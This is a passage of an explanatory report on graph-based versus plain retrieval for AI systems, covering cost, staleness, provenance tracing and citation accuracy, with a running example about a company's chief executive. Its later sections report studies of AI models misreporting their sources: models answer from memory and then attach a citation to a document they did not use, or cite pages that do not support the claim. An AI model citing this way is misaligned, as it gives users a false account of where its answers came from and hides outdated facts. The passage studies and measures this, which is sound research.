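Adding the report of 4 March to such a graph therefore takes little work. But the old profile of Ruiz remains linked to Norvik, and nothing marks it as outdated.

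### Graphs on text that doesn't change

Tests on fixed documents can show whether a graph's links are useful before staleness becomes a problem. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared plain RAG with several graph systems on old novels and medical guidelines. The table shows accuracy for three of these systems, with novels first and medicine second. HippoRAG2 uses a graph to help find relevant passages.

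| Type of question | Plain RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 60.9% / 64.7% | 49.3% / 38.6% | 60.1% / 66.3% |
| Reasoning across passages | 42.9% / 58.6% | 50.9% / 47.0% | 53.4% / 62.0% |
| Summarising | 51.3% / 65.8% | 64.4% / 41.9% | 64.1% / 63.1% |
| Creative writing | 38.3% / 60.6% | 39.1% / 53.1% | 48.3% / 68.1% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that plain RAG is about as good as graphs for simple facts, but that graphs are better for complex tasks. Their results for novels fit this conclusion well, but those for medicine are mixed. Microsoft's system did worse than plain RAG on all four types of medical question, and HippoRAG2's lead in reasoning shrank from ten points on novels to three on medicine. The design of the graph system evidently matters as much as the type of question.

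The questions may also favour graphs. The researchers turned the text into a structure of linked concepts and wrote the questions from it, so the harder ones follow the kind of links that a graph system extracts.

The graph systems differed even more in how many tokens they used. For the novels, plain RAG put an average of 879 tokens in the context window, and HippoRAG2 put in 1,008. Microsoft's system used 38,707 for a local search and 331,375 for a global one, which covers the whole collection. However, the paper's discussion gives about 40,000 for the global search, and the paper's figures for another system, LightRAG, also disagree with each other by a factor of ten. Even 40,000 tokens is about 45 times as many as plain RAG used.

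The only result about facts that change is second-hand. Xiang and colleagues cite work by Haoyu Han and colleagues in which GraphRAG was 16.6% less accurate than plain RAG on questions that needed up-to-date knowledge.

Part of the trouble is that following links brings in extra material. Zhuang and colleagues found that systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG2, retrieved somewhat more of the evidence needed for medical questions than plain RAG did. But the relevance of their results was only 37% to 55%, compared with 63% for plain RAG. In one example from Zhuang and colleagues, a question about the effects of climate change brings back passages on economic policy. For Norvik, a search that follows links could find both the report about Osei and three old articles about Ruiz. In TREK, models often had the right evidence and then dropped it because of a conflicting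 page, so finding more evidence can make an answer worse.

### Paying for structure

*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured both quality and cost. It introduced EffiRAG, which uses a graph to find passages and then has the model answer mainly from the original text. The main test used 120 broad questions on 20 documents. A judging model compared pairs of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and a system won only if the judge preferred its answer both times.

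| EffiRAG compared with | EffiRAG won | Other system won | No clear winner | Other system's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 93 | 7 | 20 | $0.952 |
| Plain RAG | 58 | 15 | 47 | $0.139 |
| Search by words and meaning | 43 | 21 | 56 | $0.145 |
| EffiRAG with no model used to build the graph | 44 | 26 | 50 | $0.226 |

Building EffiRAG's graph and answering all the questions cost $0.408. That is 57% less than LightRAG, which combines a graph with ordinary search, but almost three times as much as plain RAG. EffiRAG won 43 more comparisons with plain RAG than it lost, for an extra 27 cents, or about 0.6 cents per net win.

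That is a good price if the answers matter, but the experiment is small and its conditions favor a graph. The questions required comparisons across documents, and the documents never changed, so Zhang and colleagues paid to build each graph only once. The costs also exclude staff time. With up to 20 documents per subject, EffiRAG's cost rose to $3.24 and LightRAG's to $14.61, even though EffiRAG now skipped passages that seemed unlikely to contain useful relations.

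The original text contributed more than any other part the researchers tested. When they removed the linked passages from a test version, the judge preferred the full version in 195 of 240 decisions. A short relation can leave out a date, a condition or the word "not" that the passage includes.

A graph can also require more computation without improving accuracy. *MemCode* (2026) compares its own memory system with HippoRAG2 on 1,540 questions about long conversations, using the same stored facts for both. HippoRAG2 answered 1,200 correctly and MemCode 1,203. HippoRAG2's graph needed 12,779 additional model calls and 8.47 million additional tokens, even though the researchers built it only once and never had to update it.

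### A break-even calculation

Whether a graph pays for itself depends on how often people use it and how often its facts change. If document search is the alternative, the number of questions needed to recover the extra cost is

break-even questions = (B + U × u) ÷ (g − q)

The values below are invented to show how the calculation works over one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Extra cost of building the graph | $2,000 |
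| U | Updates in the year | 6,000 |
| u | Extra cost of each update, including some checking by staff | $0.50 |
| g | Average gain per question | $0.25 |
| q | Extra cost of answering each question | $0.05 |

The gain is based on the assumption that the graph produces five more right answers per 100 questions, each worth $5. Building and updating the graph cost $5,000 in total, and each question earns back 20 cents, so it breaks even at 25,000 questions a year.

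The result depends heavily on the mix of questions. If only one question in five involves a chain of relations and the graph doesn't help with the rest, the average gain drops to 5 cents per question. That only covers the extra cost of answering, so the graph never recovers the $5,000. If software can send just the relational questions to the graph, it again breaks even after 25,000 relational questions, but reaching that number now takes 125,000 questions overall.

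Updates cost more than construction in this example, and skipping them lowers the break-even point to 10,000 questions. But if the questions are about posts that change hands every four years, about 22% of the graph's answers will be out of date by the end of the year, and about 12% on average over the year. These outdated answers would more than cancel the graph's five-point gain over a search of up-to-date documents.

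### Arguments over when to build one

Kellogg, the architect who tracks AI news with a graph, bases his main objection on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay arguing that the best AI methods are those that improve as computing power grows. He asks whether an agent improves when its developer gives it a better model. A graph's schema, its fixed set of entity types and relations, doesn't improve with the model, so even a much better model can't query a relation that the designers left out.

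Kellogg also calls schemas brittle, because the real world keeps producing exceptions, but he values graphs for "systematic repeatable completeness". When a model searches ordinary notes for every observation of a certain kind, it has to find them all again each time, and the list varies. Suppose the user asks every month which of Norvik's suppliers share a director. A graph query gives the same list each time unless the records change, and running it takes far less computation than having a model reread the notes. Kellogg suggests that AI could maintain the graph too, which would make it less rigid.

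*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for this division of labour. Its graph tied with simpler memories on ordinary retrieval but did much better on questions about completeness, absence and chains of links. The graph also gave the current answer in all 40 trials on four decisions that people had later reversed. It did so because a rule excluded replaced records, and a table could apply the same rule. Mem0 was tested on only one of the reversals and was also right every time.

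A query's results are complete only relative to what the graph contains. If there are seven suppliers but only six were entered, the query will return the same incomplete list every time.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises developers to wait for evidence that they need a graph. The book describes a review of a new project whose design included a knowledge graph before anyone had asked the system a question. Jarmak would start with an ordinary database and word search, add a search by meaning if users often describe things in different words, and add a graph if they often ask questions that require following relationships. Jarmak also advises developers to write the test questions before comparing stores, and to keep the original records so that they can rebuild the graph if its design proves wrong.

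Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for starting simply is contested and includes no strong study. Without a graph, users may have to repeat questions or connect facts by hand. But a developer who has kept the records can add a graph later, which avoids maintaining one before knowing whether anyone will use the links.

Companies that sell graphs argue for building them sooner. Glean's *Enterprise knowledge graph cases* presents the graph as the layer most companies lack when people stop trusting AI answers. Neo4j argues in a customer story that AI makes the problems of disconnected and incomplete data worse. Both companies have a point about scattered records, since a model can't connect Norvik's suppliers to their directors if the two lists use different company names. But automation will spread errors from an outdated graph just as easily.

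Siemens, which also sells graph software, is more candid about the difficulties. It says most graph database pilots succeed and then stall, and that with traditional methods every schema change breaks the software that feeds the graph. It presents its own product as the solution to these problems.

Records Authority's *5 Knowledge Graph Myths Blocking Production* blames the stalling on missing owners more than missing software. It reports on a talk by Sequeda, one of the researchers behind the insurance test, and warns that a graph decays unless a company pays and motivates people to maintain it. It advises naming an owner for each main concept before launch and planning for source systems to change or close. If nobody at Norvik had planned for that and the company database stopped sending officers' names, the graph would keep returning the last name it received.

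## Tracing an answer to its source

If a graph keeps returning an outdated name because it hasn't received a newer one, a user can catch the problem by checking where the name came from and how old that source is. The check involves three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

### Origin, support and use

Origin is where the fact recorded in the store came from. Support is whether the cited source backs up the sentence in the briefing. Use is whether the model relied on that source when it wrote the sentence.

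| What happened | Origin known? | Source supports the sentence? | Model used the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the report of 4 March but writes that Osei started on 1 April | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model knows Osei's name from training, writes it, and then cites the report | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model copies Osei's name from an unsigned note that somebody pasted into the store | No | Yes | Yes |

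A fact can be out of date even when all three questions have good answers. Last autumn's profile, for example, has a known publisher and names Ruiz as chief executive. A model may well rely on it, and the briefing would then be fully traceable but wrong about who the chief executive is.

### Finding the training text behind an answer

A name that comes from the weights has no recorded origin, so researchers have to search for one in the training text. One approach is to estimate influence. As *Under the Influence* (2026) explains, influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if developers retrained it without a given training example. Retraining a model once for every page would cost far too much, so the method uses an approximation:

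influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(page)

g(page) is the direction in which training on the page pushes the weights, and g(answer) is the direction that would make the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training penalty curves as the weights change. For a model with seven billion weights, H would contain about 49 billion billion numbers, so practical versions must simplify it.

The result is hard to interpret when many documents state the same fact. In the earlier calculation, removing one of the 3,000 pages that named Ruiz would lower her probability by only 0.002 percentage points, so each page has almost no influence, although together they determine the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests such methods on invented facts, which can only come from the documents that state them, and reports that redundant documents and distractors make the methods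 less accurate.

A high score can also mislead, because a page might score well for sharing the style of a company profile rather than for teaching the model who runs Norvik. *Under the Influence* checks for this by training one model with the relevant pages and another without them. This gives much better evidence of cause, but doing it for every fact in a large model would take too much computation.

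The other approach is to search the training data for text that matches the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For one model from the Allen Institute for AI, that data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and a sorted index lets the system find matches without reading all of it. The system favours long and unusual phrases, keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

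If OLMoTrace found "Ana Ruiz, chief executive of Norvik" on a page from 2024, the user would know that the phrase was in the training data and could open the page to see how old it was. The model may still have learned the name elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short, common ones, so the true source no longer ranked first. Finally, the method requires the full training data, which many companies keep private.

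### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures of support for answers based on retrieved documents.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support, or if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without it.

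Suppose a short briefing draws on three sources. The report of 4 March says Osei took over from Ruiz on 1 March, the magazine profile says Ruiz has led Norvik since 2021, and the accounts show revenue grew by 6%.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Osei became chief executive on 1 March | Report, profile | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| He replaced Ana Ruiz, who had led Norvik since 2021 | Report, profile | Yes | 2 of 2 |
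| Revenue grew by 8% last year | Accounts | No | 0 of 1 |
| Norvik has forty suppliers | None | No | None to count |

citation recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

citation precision = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

The profile adds no support for the first sentence, but the second sentence needs both sources. The fourth sentence is true but still lowers recall, because these measures test whether the cited sources support a sentence, not whether it is true. For the same reason, "Ana Ruiz runs Norvik" would score perfectly if it cited the autumn profile.

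### How often citations fail

The lowest recent error rate comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study of the AI-generated answers that Google shows above its search results. The researchers collected answers to trending queries in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1%, and the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7% or so, though the software may have missed support for some of those claims.

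Chat assistants seem to cite less carefully. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and tested models from the same companies. Only 30 to 46% of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. Other citations in the answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53% of claims had support only in search results that the assistant had read but not cited. At least 15 to 20% had no support in anything the search returned. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate, perhaps because many came from the models' weights.

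Invented web addresses were rare in that study, at 1 to 2% of citations, but a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports. At least 94% of the links from the leading commercial models worked, but only 39 to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the linked page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives the example of a report that said a British investigation had closed in February 2024 but cited a government page that gave the date as 3 November.

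Citations got worse when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed their citation check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their strict method probably lowers all these figures, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it and counts an uncertain verdict as a failure. This strictness doesn't explain the decline unless the longer reports also had fewer citations per sentence.

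*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80% across an earlier set of search and research systems. These studies each define a claim and a failure differently, so they are a poor guide to which product is best. But they all show that a reader can't assume a cited page supports the sentence next to it.

### Which model introduced the error

In a system with several models, a citation can get lost when one model passes its notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors in three research systems by checking each model's output against what that model had received.

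The best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, had a citation recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6% on 50 questions. In a smaller sample, the orchestrator, the lead model that writes the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. The model that wrote the research notes made mistakes more often, in 71% of its sentences compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of its faulty notes never reached the final report, while the orchestrator's mistakes often did.

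About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, such as leaving one out or using a note that had none. The rest were claims that its material didn't support. Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the research notes with passages copied from the sources. Precision rose to 94.1% and recall to 69.7%, with no clear loss of quality. The five-point gain in recall may be partly luck, since each figure has a standard error of about four points. Giving the orchestrator the original wording still makes sense, because AI-Q's copied passages had errors only 3.8% of the time.

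### Citations added after the answer

Comparing an answer with a cited document can show whether the document supports it, but not whether the model used the document. That requires evidence about how the model produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model generates an answer without regard to the documents and then finds a document that fits it.

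Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by having a model answer a question from five passages and cite one of them. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

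The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the planted words give the cartoon passage some support for the answer. Citing it therefore doesn't prove that the model had ignored the Ledger article the first time. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough to move a citation.

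In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test. They changed a number or date everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

Across six small models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For the largest model, with about 15 billion weights, it was 8.5% when they moved the date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. Models evidently rely on memory more when the text is implausible, so the rate in ordinary use is uncertain. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

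Software that checks whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But in their test, the altered passages contradicted the value the model remembered, so a good checker should have caught the mismatch, and the result may reflect weak checking software. The problem remains when the model's memory and the document agree, because comparing the answer with the document then can't show which of the two the model used.

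This matters even when the answer is right, because the fact can go stale. Suppose a model knows from training that Osei runs Norvik, and always cites the report of 4 March without relying on it. The briefings will look well sourced, but after Osei leaves, the model may keep naming him despite a newer report. A developer could test for this beforehand by putting an invented successor in a copy of the store and checking whether the briefing changes.

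### Source links in a graph

A graph can link each fact to the passage it came from. In Graphiti, the links run both ways, so software can go from the fact that Osei runs Norvik to the original message, and from that message to every fact that came from it. Rasmussen and colleagues describe these links but left them out of their experiments, so their results don't show how often a linked message supports its fact.

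W3C's PROV standard distinguishes entities, such as documents and facts, from the activities that produce them and the agents responsible. In simplified form, Osei's record might read:

```
used(extraction 17, report of 4 March)
wasGeneratedBy(Osei fact, extraction 17)
wasDerivedFrom(Osei fact, report of 4 March)
wasAssociatedWith(extraction 17, extraction model)
```

If the extraction model later proves unreliable, a developer can use these records to find everything it wrote. But the records don't show whether the report supports the fact. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents also need to link each claim to the evidence that supports or contradicts it.

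References in Wikidata have a similar limit. A reference often gives a web address and the date an editor consulted it, but the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. The page may also have changed since then. For example, a page that was correctly cited for a company's old headquarters might now give the new address.

Advocates of graphs reasonably argue that a link from one fact to one short passage is easier to check than a citation to a forty-page document. But if the report had said that Osei would take over "subject to shareholder approval", the extraction step might have dropped that condition. A model that received only the extracted fact would then lack the condition, although a person who followed the link would see it.

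A document store can have equally precise source links. Gao and colleagues divided their documents into 100-word passages, partly because people can check short passages more easily. The stronger case for a graph is answers that combine several facts. A query for suppliers whose directors once worked with Osei can return the whole chain of facts, with a source for each. Software computes the result from those records, so it is clear which ones it used. A query on ordinary tables can do the same, and in either case the model still has to report the result accurately.

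### Withdrawing a source

Suppose the report of 4 March was a hoax and Ruiz never left. With source links, software can find what the report added and undo it:

```
withdraw(source):
    for each fact linked to the source:
        remove the link
        if no other source supports the fact, stop returning it
    for each end date that depended only on the source:
        restore the earlier, open-ended fact
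    mark summaries and notes built from these facts for rewriting
```

Each date needs its own link to a source, because the dates in one row can come from different documents. In the bi-temporal table, the row for Ruiz's completed term takes its start date from the 2021 company notice and its end date from the report. If the software hid every row linked to the report, Norvik would have no chief executive at all. If it kept that row because the notice still supports it, Ruiz would still appear to have left.

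The number of sources can also mislead. If two newspapers repeated the hoax, Osei's appointment still appears to have two sources after the report is removed. A PROV record could show that both articles derived from the report, but only if somebody had entered that connection.

Plain document search makes part of this easier. Deleting the report from the store also deletes the passages a search could return, and there are no extracted facts to find and remove. A graph needs source links for removal partly because it stores facts copied from the document.

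Summaries are a problem for both kinds of store. In Zep's design, as Rasmussen and colleagues describe it, the software updates a group's summary when a new entity joins the group. Withdrawing a fact adds no entity, so without a separate trigger the summary could go on describing Osei as Norvik's chief executive. Saved briefings also need correcting when a fact is withdrawn.

The weights are hardest to correct. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may have trained on the hoax and on articles that repeated it. Matching software could find those pages if the training data were open, and retraining without them would remove their effect, but at great expense. A model trained to look facts up in an external database stores fewer facts in its weights, so there is less to correct. For other models, the practical remedy is to put the correction in the context window and check that the model follows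 it. A log of which facts went into each briefing would also let the developer warn the users who had already received Osei's name.
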